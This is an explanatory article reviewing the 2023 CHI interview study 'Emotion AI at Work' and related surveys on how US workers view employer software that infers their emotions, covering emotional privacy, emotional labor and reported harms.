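# "Emotion AI at Work": the 2023 study by Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi on surveillance and emotional labor

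## What did the study ask, and how was it done?

*Emotion AI at Work* (2023), by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi, is an interview study of how US workers view software that infers their emotions on the job. The researchers, all at the University of Michigan, presented it at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They interviewed 15 people, six of whom reported that their employer used such software. From the interviews, they argued that the software intrudes on what they call emotional privacy, pushes workers to display the feelings their employer wants, and exposes them to a wide range of harms.

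### What emotion AI does, and what its sellers promise

Emotion AI is software said to infer, or respond to, people's emotions and moods. Its reliability is disputed. It analyzes facial movements, voices, written text, body signals such as heart rate, or traces of behavior such as how someone uses a computer. It then labels or scores the person as, for example, stressed, angry, tired or engaged. Researchers call the resulting records emotion data.

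Employers handle those records in different ways. Roemmich and colleagues describe programs that combine data from email, security logs, wearable sensors, eye trackers, outside social media and location tracking, then search it for signs of wellbeing or sentiment without employees' knowledge. In some systems, supervisors and department heads can see the results. In others, a security team controls the results more tightly and uses them to look for insider threats, meaning employees who might endanger the company. An employer may also adopt wearables that estimate the wearer's state in real time, with the aim of changing how people behave.

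Employers hear that emotion AI will raise productivity and sales, reduce safety and security incidents, and improve staff wellbeing. Roemmich and colleagues write that these gains are not scientifically established. Two pages later, they call the potential benefits to organizations "well-established", citing two notes by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Those notes are industry research for business clients, so the earlier, more cautious wording is preferable.

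Two other studies from the same research group document the sales pitch in more detail. For *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues read the public websites of 229 services that offer emotion AI for recruitment. The sellers presented it as a solution to inaccurate hiring decisions, recruits who fit badly, and inauthentic candidates. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Andalibi later summed up the promise about authenticity as knowing who a company's future employees "truly are".

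Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, analyzed 86 patent applications. The applicants wanted to collect data broadly, and many claimed their systems could reveal workers' internal states, including ones the workers meant to conceal. Many also treated the software's estimates as facts that could justify hiring someone, firing them or calling the police. In one patent, the inventors suggested that an employer use scores for tiredness, stress and "negative attitude to work" to decide whom to lay off and whom to promote. Most applicants wrote little or nothing about the data they would use to train their systems.

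Websites are advertising, and a patent application describes what an inventor hopes to build. Boyd and Andalibi grant that an application is a poor guide to how an invention is meant to be used. They argue only that patents, taken together, give some indication of where an industry is heading. If so, the industry is still heading in the same direction. According to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon and Nvidia have filed patents for inferring emotion from voice or audio, and Meta has patented a wearable that analyzes its wearer's emotions.

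Some of this is already in use. MetLife, the insurer, monitors the pitch and tone of its call-center agents' voices, and Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot named Patty that rates employees' friendliness, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Patty is a borderline case because it may not infer feelings. In Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Chris Woolston describes it as tracking whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you, which a program could do by spotting words. Call-center assistants are clearer examples. Equitable Growth (2026) reports on some that track the tone and emotion of calls and suggest what the worker should say next.

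### How many employers use it?

The number most often attached to emotion AI is that half of large US employers use it. The number does not hold up.

In the 2023 paper, Roemmich and colleagues cite one industry estimate that 50% of US employers will be using emotion AI to monitor employees' mental wellbeing by 2024. The estimate comes from a 2021 Gartner note titled *Emotional Wellness Will Rescue Your Organization and Distributed Workforce*. Boyd and Andalibi give much the same forecast for "organizations". In *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, a 2024 article for The Conversation, Andalibi instead writes in the present tense that over 50% of large US employers use emotion AI.

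Her link for that sentence appears to lead to a different Gartner publication, a 2019 article by Brian Kropp on the future of employee monitoring. Gartner had surveyed 239 large corporations in 2018 about "nontraditional" monitoring. CFN's *Workplace tracking is growing fast. Most workers don’t seem very concerned* reports that more than half of them used methods such as tracking who met with whom, analyzing the text of emails and social-media messages, searching phone transcripts or collecting genetic data. In SHRM's *Watching the Workers*, a feature for personnel managers, Kropp gave slightly lower figures. He said that about 30% of large employers used such monitoring in 2015 and 46% in 2018, and he projected well over 50% for the following year. His examples were email text, computer logs and employees' movements. A company could run emotion AI on its email, but nothing in these accounts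 suggests that Gartner counted how many did. The 2024 sentence therefore seems to apply a figure for monitoring in general to emotion AI specifically.

A survey by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, comes closer. It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a trade-union summary, puts the share of US firms that monitor workers' conversations and emails at 55%. The OECD's full wording for the category is "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". The figure can't be used as a rate for emotion AI, because the category would include a firm that scans outgoing mail for leaked documents and leave out one that only reads faces on camera.

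Market forecasts also vary widely. The hiring study cites a forecast of $43.3 billion by 2024, Andalibi's 2025 article cites $446.6 billion by 2032, and The Decoder repeats The Atlantic's estimate of $9 billion by 2030. The forecasters presumably define the market very differently. Emotion AI is on sale and large companies use it, but the share of US workers subject to it is unknown.

### Emotional labor and the older history

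The study draws on the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's concept of emotional labor, which means inducing or suppressing feelings in order to show the emotion a job requires. For example, a hotel receptionist stays warm and apologetic to a guest who is shouting about a bill, whatever the receptionist feels. Workers can do this through surface acting, which changes only their expression, or through deep acting, in which they try to change the feeling itself, perhaps by imagining that the guest has had a terrible day. Boyd and Andalibi point to research linking emotional labor with stress, burnout and lower job satisfaction, and note that this labor falls most heavily on service workers and on jobs that Americans have traditionally treated as women's work.

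Emotional labor depends on a difference between the emotions workers feel and the ones they express. A manager within earshot can judge whether a receptionist sounds pleasant. With emotion AI, the manager can also get an estimate of what the receptionist feels, on every call.

Employers wanted such knowledge long before they had software for it. According to Roemmich and colleagues, American companies began using surveys and interviews in the 1920s to draw out employees' "latent or unconscious sentiments". By the 1960s psychological and personality tests were common. In the hiring study, Roemmich and colleagues describe one of them, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which screened for traits such as neuroticism and for conformity to gender expectations. Lie detectors were widespread by the late 1970s. They included voice stress analyzers, which are probably the nearest ancestor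 of software that scores a call-center agent's tone. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which barred most private employers from using lie detectors. Roemmich and colleagues treat that law as a notable exception in a century when monitoring mostly expanded unchecked. Employers began using keystroke logging, screen capture and video surveillance in the 1980s and still use them.

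### The questions and the interviews

Roemmich and colleagues set out to answer three research questions:

1. How do workers generally perceive emotion AI in the workplace?
2. How do they adapt their behavior in response to it, or expect to?
3. What consequences have they experienced, or do they anticipate?

They asked workers these questions because, they argue, people on the weaker side of a power relation are best placed to identify its harms. They committed to this view before the first interview. As a result, the study contains no employer's account of why a company bought a system or what it got for the money.

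The researchers recruited volunteers through occupation-related Reddit forums, Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a service that supplies research participants. They used a screening survey to ask volunteers what kinds of information their employers processed about them (the options included emotions, mood, stress, attentiveness, engagement and opinions), whether a tool inferred this information automatically or workers reported it themselves, and which devices the employers used. The researchers classed people who reported automatic inference as aware of emotion AI.

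Of the 15 people they interviewed, six were aware and nine were not. They coded the aware participants Pc and the unaware ones Pn. The aware participants were three customer service representatives, a schoolteacher, a healthcare aide and a research and development associate. The unaware participants included a custodian, a social worker, an insurance claims adjuster and an immigration officer. Nine of the 15 were women.

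The interviews took place over Zoom between June and October 2021. Each lasted about 90 minutes, and participants received $35. Discussing an employer's practices could put a worker at risk, so the researchers got permission to take consent verbally instead of on signed forms, which would have tied names to the study. Each interview first covered the person's job and the monitoring they knew about, then their own experience of the technology, its effect on coworkers and managers, and finally privacy.

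Unaware participants had no experience of the technology, so the interviewers built a scenario from monitoring these participants already knew. For example, if someone had mentioned security cameras, the interviewer asked them to imagine those cameras detecting or predicting their feelings. The interviewers avoided "AI", "surveillance" and "mental health" unless the participant used the words first. They asked directly about privacy only at the end, and only if the subject had not already come up.

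Roemmich, the first author, led the analysis using grounded theory, a method in which the researcher builds categories from the material instead of testing a preset hypothesis. She labeled the transcripts line by line, using participants' own words where she could, grouped the labels into themes, and checked each new transcript against the existing themes. The team met weekly to discuss and refine the themes. She then organized the analysis around privacy. The authors write that they did not begin with emotional labor or any theory of privacy in mind, and brought these in after noticing parallels. They stopped recruiting when the analysis produced no new themes.

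### Limits of the design

The study relied on workers' own reports to establish whether they were aware of emotion AI at work. The screening options were broad enough that someone whose employer scores "engagement" from computer activity could land in the same group as someone whose employer scores the emotion in their voice. The interviewers asked aware participants what the tool was called and how they thought it got its information, which is some safeguard, but the authors report no independent check on what any employer was running. They note only that the standard limitations of self-report apply. They say more about the nine participants in the other group. Employers can feed existing data into emotion AI without disclosing it, so some of the nine may have been subject to it all along, and the two groups may differ only in what they know.

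In the paper's appendix, the authors write that they invited only people who reported automatic collection of such information. Read literally, that rule would have left no unaware participants. In the methods section, they describe recruiting people who knew of employer monitoring in general, which does not clear this up.

Most of the aware participants worked with the public. The authors suggest that people in such jobs may be more likely to be subject to emotion AI, or to notice it, because their work is already emotionally demanding. They concede that the effects may differ in occupations where employers do not usually manage workers' feelings. This matters a great deal for the claims about emotional labor, since one would expect that theory to fit customer service best.

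Nine of the 15 participants were imagining the technology, and people are not especially good at predicting how they would react to something they have never lived with. The authors acknowledge that critics doubt whether findings from scenarios carry over to real life. They answer that they based each scenario on monitoring the person had actually experienced, and that the same themes appeared in both groups. The overlap does show that people who know the technology shared the unaware participants' worries. But both groups answered nearly the same questions and the same researcher led the coding of both, so the shared themes could also reflect a common distrust of employers. For any given finding, it helps to check whether the speaker is a Pc or a Pn.

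To limit bias, the authors tried to phrase questions neutrally, used participants' own vocabulary, and recruited people who knew of workplace monitoring in general, so as not to attract only those already worried about emotion AI. The published protocol still leans slightly toward negative experiences. Interviewers could ask about a time the tool sensed an emotion the worker did not want the employer to see, or about attempts to stop it from sensing how they felt. None of the listed questions is directly about how the tool had benefited the worker, although participants could have raised benefits in reply to several of the open questions.

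Fifteen interviews cannot show how common any view or experience is in the workforce, or even in one occupation. The authors acknowledge this and say they were not aiming for generalizability. They argue that the validity of this kind of study comes from the depth of each interview rather than from counting. They suggest that later researchers use larger surveys to compare attitudes across occupations and identity groups.

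## How does emotion AI affect workers' privacy and emotional labor?

Privacy was the main theme of the interviews. Participants accepted that an employer may care how they come across at work, which they saw as a matter of professionalism, but they objected to software that infers their feelings from their outward expressions. Roemmich and colleagues report three reasons for this objection: feelings are none of an employer's business, records of feelings are as sensitive as health records, and automatic inference removes the choice of whether to share them.

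### Why workers saw an invasion of privacy

Pn12, who worked in media services, thought his employer should look at his output and leave his mood alone: "just let me do my job." Pn8, a schoolteacher, said her employer pays her to work, not to have conversations about how she feels.

The participants' reasoning works best in jobs where the worker's manner is separate from the output. A call center pays for a pleasant manner, so an agent cannot easily claim that her tone is none of the company's business. She can still claim that the feeling behind her tone is private, which is roughly the distinction participants made.

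Several participants compared emotion data with medical information. Pn9, a custodian, said that an employer should keep it private in the same way, and called collecting it "a total invasion of your privacy, like in an acute way." Pn11, a social worker, asked why it should be any different from information about depression or anxiety.

Pn11 also said she could accept a staff survey that asked how she felt, because she could choose whether to answer. Software that studied how she wrote or how her body reacted would not give her that choice, and she compared it to being under a microscope. A worker can object to this without having anything to hide. Pn8 said the software might show that she was really happy in her job, and she didn't think anybody needed to know that either.

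All four speakers are Pn participants, who were imagining the technology. Roemmich and colleagues attribute these views to participants in general, but in the part of the paper on perceptions of privacy, they quote nobody who knew of emotion AI at their own workplace. The direct evidence comes later, when participants who did know of it describe guarding their faces and voices.

### Three theories of privacy

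The authors use three existing theories to interpret these objections:

- **Contextual integrity.** Helen Nissenbaum holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which it takes place.
- **Privacy regulation.** Irwin Altman describes privacy as a constant adjustment of boundaries with other people, in which a person tries to match the privacy they actually have to the privacy they desire.
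- **Communication privacy management.** Sandra Petronio argues that people believe they own their private information, share that ownership with those they tell, and feel violated when someone breaks the rules for handling it.

Nissenbaum's theory explains the views of Pn12 and Pn8, who understood employment to mean that employers receive information about work but not about inner feelings. "Emotion AI at Work" also applies the theory to the sensitivity of emotion data. Altman's theory fits the contrast between the software and the staff survey, because Pn11 decides how open to be when she fills in a form, whereas the software could leave her with less privacy than she wants. Pn11 also said of her emotions, "That's mine," which matches Petronio's idea of ownership.

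The choice of theory matters if emotion AI becomes common, because someone who looked only at current norms might conclude that a routine practice no longer violates anything. Roemmich and colleagues worry that unrestrained monitoring could shift norms in this way. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses this problem by also requiring a judgment about whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, as Roemmich explains in her doctoral dissertation, *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (2025). Under Petronio's theory, a worker doesn't need this extra step, because she can claim to own her feelings whatever other employers do.

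### How the software enforces a cheerful manner

Pc6, a customer service representative, said that software analyzed her calls as they took place. If it inferred that she was "not perky enough," it sent her what she called a whisper, telling her to smile more and adding "you got this!" She was then expected to sound brighter while the software kept analyzing the call.

Uncertainty about the monitoring adds to the pressure from the prompts. Aware participants said they could not see what information the software produced or how their employer used it. They feared that it would detect when they fell short and that their employer would hold this against them. A worker who never knows when it is safe to stop performing performs all the time. Pc7, a healthcare aide, called the software an "authority" that disciplines workers and makes them obey the rules, including those about emotion.

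Supervisors have always listened in on some calls, but they can't listen to everyone at once, so an agent who has just dealt with an abusive customer may get a minute to sound tired. Continuous monitoring removes that minute. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that emotion AI may work as a tool for enforcing emotional labor. The evidence is firmer here than for the privacy objections, since participants Pc6 and Pc7 were both describing their own jobs. But it is narrow, because both women worked with the public in roles where employers expected warmth before any software arrived. The claim that fear leads workers to perform constantly is also partly the researchers' interpretation.

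The software in Pc6's account only has to score how she sounds and compare the score with a target, which doesn't require inferring what she feels. An employer could therefore partly address the privacy objection by promising to measure tone and never infer feelings, but the pressure to sound cheerful would be the same. The study's complaint about employers controlling the emotions workers express is easy to confuse with its complaint about employers learning the emotions workers feel.

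### Performing one feeling to hide another

The most original claim in "Emotion AI at Work" is that workers also use emotional labor to protect their privacy, by keeping their employer from finding out what they feel. Researchers have mostly studied emotional labor as something that employers demand and workers suffer from.

The study's main example is Pc1, a high school teacher. While she taught remotely, software analyzed her facial expressions and tone of voice, and the results formed part of her performance metrics. She did not want her employer to learn, for instance, that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan. Even if she kept quiet about it, her face might reveal it. So she worked at controlling her expressions and lowered her voice to stop the software from inferring that she was stressed or upset.

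Pc1's behavior would have looked like obedience to a school that wanted calm, pleasant teachers. Only she could report that her motive was different, and a researcher with only the software's scores would have counted her as compliant. This is a good argument for studying the question through interviews.

Pn14, an immigration officer for the federal government, described a similar mask in a workplace where he knew of no emotion AI. Administrative demands sometimes conflicted with officers' personal values. Officers were expected to "grind it and just keep going," and he said it was unsafe to voice what they felt. He feared that emotion AI would identify those who disliked a change, even though they had said nothing, and that they could lose their jobs.

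Pc1 masked her emotions because of the software, and Pn14 fears that it would detect the emotions he already masks. "Emotion AI at Work" combines the two concerns, arguing that emotion AI demands more emotional labor while weakening the protection that this labor gives. These effects partly conflict. Pc1's effort protected her privacy if it fooled the software and was wasted otherwise, but she couldn't tell which. That uncertainty is probably enough to keep a worker masking their emotions.

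The protection seems to come from surface acting. Deep acting could hide Pc1's irritation only by replacing it with another feeling, which would leave her nothing to protect. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi do not draw this distinction when they discuss privacy. They also attribute the practice to aware participants but quote only Pc1, so it is unclear how many of the six behaved as she did.

### The "inner jewel" and emotional privacy

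"Emotion AI at Work" builds its idea of emotional privacy on Hochschild's image of an "inner jewel," the part of a worker's inner life that even the most controlling employer cannot access. The company can require a worker to smile, but what she thinks of the customer remains her own. Hochschild saw that this arrangement lets an institution reach deep into someone's emotional life while appearing to respect their privacy.

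Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi write that a worker's smile can protect the feelings behind it. Emotion AI gives employers a way around this protection by inferring those feelings. Workers then lose emotional privacy, which "Emotion AI at Work" defines as "privacy over one's emotions." This means being able to manage whether, and how much, other people know about what you feel.

Roemmich and colleagues present this thin definition as a starting point and leave open how emotional privacy relates to privacy of the body or of thought. Their conference poster describes the right to emotional privacy as covering both privacy over emotions and freedom from emotional manipulation. Either can be violated without the other. A manager can play on a worker's guilt without any data, and an employer can record a worker's sadness and never act on it.

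In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi develop the idea using Alan Westin's four states of privacy. People can keep an emotion to themselves, share it only with those close to them, feel it without anyone identifying them, or set limits on what others know and expect them to respect those limits. Pc1 was trying to do the last of these.

In her dissertation, Roemmich gives another reason why emotional privacy matters. Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, she treats emotions as judgments about what matters to a person. On this view, someone who learns what you feel also learns something about what you value and believe. This fits the interviews better than the comparison with medical records does, because Pc1 and Pn14 were hiding disagreement with their employers, not an illness. An employer who could read that disagreement from workers' faces would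 know roughly who the dissenters were.

"Emotion AI at Work" claims that emotion AI intrudes more deeply than earlier surveillance, which mostly recorded what workers did. The paper's own history of the subject weakens this claim, since employers were already using personality tests and lie detectors decades ago to learn what workers thought and felt. A stronger reason to consider emotion AI new is that workers no longer have to take part. Someone taking a personality test knows about it and can shade the answers, whereas emotion AI can analyze the calls, messages and video that a job produces anyway.

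### Testing the privacy claim with a survey

Roemmich and Andalibi asked a larger group about the privacy claim. They surveyed 300 US adults chosen to match the country by age, sex and race, and a separate sample of 385 made up of people of color, people with experience of mental illness, and people of minority genders. They collected answers from October 2021, the month the interviews ended, to February 2022. The article was still under review at ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction when Roemmich included the survey in her dissertation, with the same workplace figures. No journal version seems to have appeared since.

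The survey used vignettes, short scenarios in which the researchers change one detail at a time. Each participant rated one set of scenarios about an employer and another about a healthcare provider, in random order. In every scenario, the employer or provider used a computer program to detect the participant's emotional states, either from what they said or wrote and how they said it, or from images of their facial expressions. The two settings, two types of data and 14 possible purposes made 56 scenarios in all. Participants rated each one from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable).

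Average comfort with the workplace scenarios was 32.5 in the representative sample and 32.6 in the minoritized one, compared with 49.7 and 50.0 for healthcare. People judged the same kind of inference differently depending on who received it, as Nissenbaum's theory predicts. Opinions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 points, so a fair number of people must have been comfortable with at least some workplace uses.

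Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi nevertheless argue that underlying comfort was lower in healthcare, because their regression models had lower intercepts there. As they describe the models, an intercept is the predicted rating of someone who scores zero on trust and the other belief scales. Few patients fit that description, so the plain averages are a better guide.

Participants viewed the use of facial images less favorably than the use of speech or text. In the workplace results, comfort was 2.7 points higher for speech or text than for facial images in the representative sample, and 4.3 points higher in the minoritized sample. One passage in the manuscript's introduction states the opposite, evidently by mistake, and Roemmich states it correctly in the dissertation.

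Purpose made a somewhat larger difference. The table shows the change in workplace comfort, in points, for each purpose compared with the general purpose of giving employers "data-driven insights" into wellbeing.

| Employer's purpose | Representative sample | Minoritized sample |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a risk of harm to others | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| Sharing data with academic researchers | +4.2 | +1.3* |
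| Detecting a risk of self-harm | +3.2 | +2.6 |
| Inferring mental health for groups only | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| Finding who needs support, to plan services | +2.2 | +3.8 |
| Assessing job performance | −0.9* | −2.6 |
| Diagnosing mental illness early | −1.3* | −2.5 |
| Inferring an individual's mental health | −3.5 | −3.7 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

These results qualify what Pn12 and Pn8 said. People object less when the purpose is one they already expect an employer to care about, such as safety, or when nobody is singled out. Nissenbaum's theory describes an information flow by its type, subject, sender, recipient and conditions, and Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that it should include purpose as a sixth element. Less discomfort doesn't amount to approval, though, since average comfort works out to under 40 even for preventing harm to others, the purpose people judged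 most favorably.

Trust in the employer mattered more to people's comfort with emotion AI than any purpose it was used for. Other things being equal, each extra point of trust on a 100-point scale went with about half a point more comfort in the representative sample and 0.4 in the minoritized one. This suggests that some of what the interviewees said about emotion AI may reflect what they thought of employers.

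Trust only partly explained how comfortable people were. At the same level of trust, people who considered emotional information more sensitive were less comfortable, while general concern about privacy made no detectable difference. This supports Pn9 and Pn11's view that emotion data is special. However, participants reported all these beliefs after rating the scenarios, so the ratings may have influenced their answers.

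The scenarios also showed employers in a fairly favorable light. Participants had to assume that they had consented to the monitoring, that the employer could keep the data for as long as the law allowed, and that, unless told otherwise, the employer would not share it. Many of the stated purposes implied some benefit to workers. Participants' comfort was still low, which strengthens the finding. But every scenario carried the same assumptions, so the survey cannot show how much consent or confidentiality matters. Participants also did not rate an ordinary staff survey for comparison, and Pn11's point about choice remains untested.

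There is no such test of the emotional labor findings. None of the 14 purposes was to make workers sound more cheerful, and the researchers did not ask whether people would change their expressions in response. The closest purpose was assessing job performance, which participants in the minoritized sample judged worse than general insights into wellbeing. The evidence on how workers manage their faces and voices when software analyzes them still comes from the interviews, mainly the accounts of Pc1, Pc6 and Pc7.

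## What harms did workers report, and do larger surveys agree?

Participants described harms beyond the effort of managing their faces and voices for the software, from constant worry to a colleague's lost job. To sort these harms, Roemmich and colleagues used a 2022 typology by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, which lists seven kinds of harm that privacy violations can cause. Citron and Solove did not write it specifically for AI.

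The table separates what aware participants (Pc) went through themselves, or saw happen to a colleague, from what unaware participants (Pn) expected.

| Kind of harm | Experienced, or seen in a colleague | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Pc3 worried throughout the time his call center analyzed webcam recordings | Pn15 expected to relax only outside work; Pn10 expected to feel "a bit paranoid" |
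| Autonomy | Pc1's school district told teachers how to feel; Pc3 felt obliged to sign a consent form | Pn12 expected workers to start thinking in more "company-oriented" ways |
| Physical | Pc3 and Pc6 said the monitoring drained their energy | Pn8 expected anger to raise her blood pressure |
| Economic | Pc3 saw managers doubt a colleague after a review that used emotion data | Pn11 feared missing a promotion |
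| Reputational | No example | Pn5 feared that the software would misread her face |
| Relationship | Pc3 and Pc7 felt that their employers did not trust them | Pn12 expected to feel disregarded |
| Discrimination | Pc7's pregnant colleague left after pressure over her mood | Pn13, a manager, thought the data would help justify firing someone |

Aware participants gave examples of every kind of harm except damage to reputation, but all of these examples came from four people. One of them, a customer service representative (Pc3), gave examples of five of the seven kinds. "Emotion AI at Work" doesn't quote Pc2 or Pc4 anywhere in its findings, so they may have had the same complaints or none.

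The evidence for physical harm is the weakest. Pc6 said that the monitoring "drains the snot out of" her, which most people would call exhaustion, not bodily injury. Pn8 was only guessing about her blood pressure, and "Emotion AI at Work" goes further by citing medical research that links blood pressure spikes to organ damage. The economic example is also mild on its own. A performance review that combined video-based emotion tracking with other data suggested that Pc3's colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to question whether the colleague was "up to the role." Pc3 did not report that the colleague lost pay or the job. Pc1 and Pc7 described more serious economic threats, which appear under other headings.

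Pn5, who supervised a production line with dangerous machinery, saw the value of software that detected when someone was tired, but she worried that emotion AI could harm her reputation. People already took her for stern or upset when she was happy, and she expected software to make the same mistake. She also worried about what would happen if it correctly detected anger, since a person can be furious without intending to hurt anyone. Roemmich and colleagues add that an employer alerted to an angry worker may feel compelled to act, because ignoring the alert could look negligent if violence followed.

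Pc3 described how monitoring affected relationships at work. Everyone at his call center complained about it, but only face to face, so that the company would not record them. His boss sometimes overheard and stayed neutral. Workers will find it hard to organize a complaint if they are afraid to put it in writing.

### Who decides what a score means

An employer can reward or punish a worker based on how it thinks the worker feels, and the worker usually can't do the same to the employer. Three accounts show how emotion data could increase that advantage.

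Pc7, a healthcare aide, told the interviewers about a colleague whose pregnancy affected her mood. The colleague had not yet told their employer she was pregnant when it raised concerns about her negative emotions and about "mistakes," meaning that she was not warm enough with patients. She felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer did not adjust its expectations and eventually told her to improve or quit. Pc7 said that her colleague tried her best, but that knowing about the monitoring put her under more pressure. The colleague eventually left.

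Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi conclude that the employer got around its duty not to discriminate by using emotional expression as a performance standard. The account is secondhand, and nobody interviewed the colleague or the employer. A supervisor could also have decided that she seemed cold without using software. Still, she had to disclose a private medical fact to respond to an inference about her feelings, and the disclosure did not protect her.

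Pc1, the high school teacher who guarded her expressions during remote lessons, described her own experience. Her district used the software's inferences to "coach" teachers, telling them that they were not expressing themselves "the right way" and warning that they "might not get rehired." Pc1 said the coaching also covered what teachers should feel about their lesson plans and how they should think. This helps explain why she worked so hard to hide her disagreement with a lesson plan.

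Pc1's case, which Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi treat as emotional manipulation, may be better described as coercion. Manipulation usually works by getting around a person's judgment, whereas Pc1 clearly understood what the district wanted and what might happen if she refused. The distinction matters because a teacher can recognize the pressure and still be subject to it.

Pn13, a woman who works as an audit manager, liked the idea of emotion AI when she imagined it in use. She recalled having to dismiss a female employee "without cause" a couple of years earlier, and thought the technology could have supplied "concrete data" to "build a case." She wanted managers to be able to use it as needed, and thought it would be especially useful for detecting emotions in women that were "extreme, and over the top and inappropriate." She said that women are stereotyped as more emotional and need to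 keep their emotions out of the workplace.

Pn13's account may be the most revealing of the three, even though it is hypothetical. Other participants feared that managers would use emotion data as a pretext, and workers who distrust their employer might exaggerate that risk. Pn13 had no such motive, because she was describing what she saw as a benefit. Her remarks show that the fear is plausible, though not that employers actually use the software this way. The patent whose inventors suggested using emotion scores to choose whom to lay off also supports the fear.

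### Three harms the typology may miss

Roemmich and colleagues argue that Citron and Solove's typology does not fully capture three further harms, all of which involve emotional labor.

Workers associated emotion AI with heavier emotional labor and estrangement from themselves. Pn11, a social worker who provided mental health care, already had to watch her own reactions while paying attention to clients. She expected that with emotion AI she would also have to guard against whatever the software was trying to infer, leaving less attention for the client. Pc6, who had experienced the technology, spoke of "getting nowhere" while everything counted against her metrics. "Emotion AI at Work" connects this to Hochschild's warning that people who manage their feelings for pay can lose touch with them. Pn15 similarly expected to be disappointed in herself for suppressing who she was.

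The burden of staying pleasant at work was unequal. Pc6 and Pc7, both Black women, had to stay pleasant toward people who were racist to them. Some of Pc6's customers refused her help once they realized she was a Black woman, but her employer still expected her to be upbeat for the whole conversation. Some of Pc7's patients insulted her while her employer's software analyzed audio and video of her in real time. Neither woman mentioned any allowance for such abuse.

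Both women found a purpose in staying calm. Pc6 wanted to give a racist customer such good service that the person would think differently about Black people. Pc7 said she was choosing to "be the bigger person." "Emotion AI at Work" treats this as extra work that discrimination imposes on only some workers. That is plausible, but two interviews can't establish how much heavier the burden is, and the study did not compare these women with white colleagues doing the same jobs under the same software. The racism predates the software, but continuous monitoring takes away the moment of respite after an insult.

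**Some workers felt pressure to limit what they let themselves feel.** Pc1 said her students might call her fat or ask whether she had a boyfriend. Teachers learn not to show anger at such remarks, but under the monitoring she felt she was not even allowed to be angry, since a teacher who got "a little heated" would be investigated. Pc7 described "overwhelming" pressure from wanting to feel something of her own, apart from the organization, and being unable to.

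It is hard to know how literally Pc1 meant this, because she also described hiding stress from the software, which implies that she still felt it. Perhaps she suppressed some feelings and only concealed others. She may also have meant that having the feeling was dangerous because her face might reveal it. In either case, she was trying to control the emotion itself as well as its display, which Hochschild would call deep acting. We can't tell from the interviews whether the software changed what she felt.

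These harms mostly look like old kinds with a new cause. Exhaustion and hopelessness are psychological harms, as Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi partly concede. The unequal burden describes who suffers most from emotional labor, and it overlaps heavily with discrimination. Roemmich and her colleagues reply that discrimination harm, as Citron and Solove describe it, leaves a mark of shame, whereas Pc6 and Pc7 were working to challenge prejudice. But an unfair burden is no less discriminatory because someone finds a dignified way to bear it.

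Pressure on what workers feel is the strongest candidate for a new kind of harm. Autonomy harms restrict what people choose to do, and people don't really choose to feel angry at an insult. One could stretch the category to cover this pressure, but that would blur the difference between choosing and feeling. Estrangement is a weaker candidate, although "distress" doesn't fully describe losing touch with one's own feelings.

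The typology also fits badly because it classifies injuries caused by privacy violations, but software that only scored Pc6's tone could still exhaust her.

### What 395 adults expected

In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analyzed written answers from 395 US adults, 289 from a representative sample and 106 from an additional sample of people with marginalized identities. They asked participants what benefits and risks, if any, they associated with emotion AI at work, and which aspects of their identity had shaped their comfort with it.

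About 32% saw no benefit to themselves. The others named at least one, and many named serious risks as well.

| Benefits participants named | Share | Concerns participants named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for and awareness of health | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Earlier detection of health conditions | 15.9% | Wrong inferences that employers believe | 36% |
| Better management of performance and workload | 15.4% | Unjust decisions on firing, pay or promotion | 33.4% |
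| A safer workplace | 10.9% | More power for employers | 19.7% |
| Less stigma around mental health | 5% | Bias and discrimination | 15.9% |
| Less biased decisions | 3% | Worse performance at work | 8.1% |

Whether participants expected help or harm depended more on how they thought employers would act than on what they thought the software would detect. One man thought it could alert his employer when he was burnt out, so that someone would help. A woman with bipolar depression thought it would help her find ways of coping at home as well as at work. Another participant, who had several health conditions, thought an employer could use the same kind of information to fire people, refuse them raises or force them onto unpaid leave.

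The survey answers broadly agree with the interviews. Loss of privacy was the most common concern, and a third of participants feared the kind of decision that Pn13 wanted to justify. 7.6% said they would change their behavior or feelings to suit the software. One woman would "fake a smile" to keep her employer from knowing her mental state, much as Pc1 did. A disabled participant expected to spend so much energy masking, even alone in an office, that their work would suffer. Another 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting or turning down a job, though the researchers point out that many workers can't afford to.

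Participants wrote down whatever came to mind and the researchers counted it, so these percentages measure how many people mentioned a view, not how many hold it. The 7.6% is better read as the share who raised the subject unprompted. Someone who didn't mention faking a smile might still fake one, particularly since none of the three questions was about how participants would react.

The answers about benefits need to be read with extra care. Participants wrote them after rating the workplace scenarios in the vignette survey that Roemmich and Andalibi later analyzed. Those scenarios gave mostly helpful purposes for emotion AI, which reappear among the benefits participants named. Corvite and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may have made participants more favorable toward the technology. Even so, a third saw no benefit to themselves. The two people who coded the answers also agreed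 less often about benefits (0.735, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about concerns (0.85).

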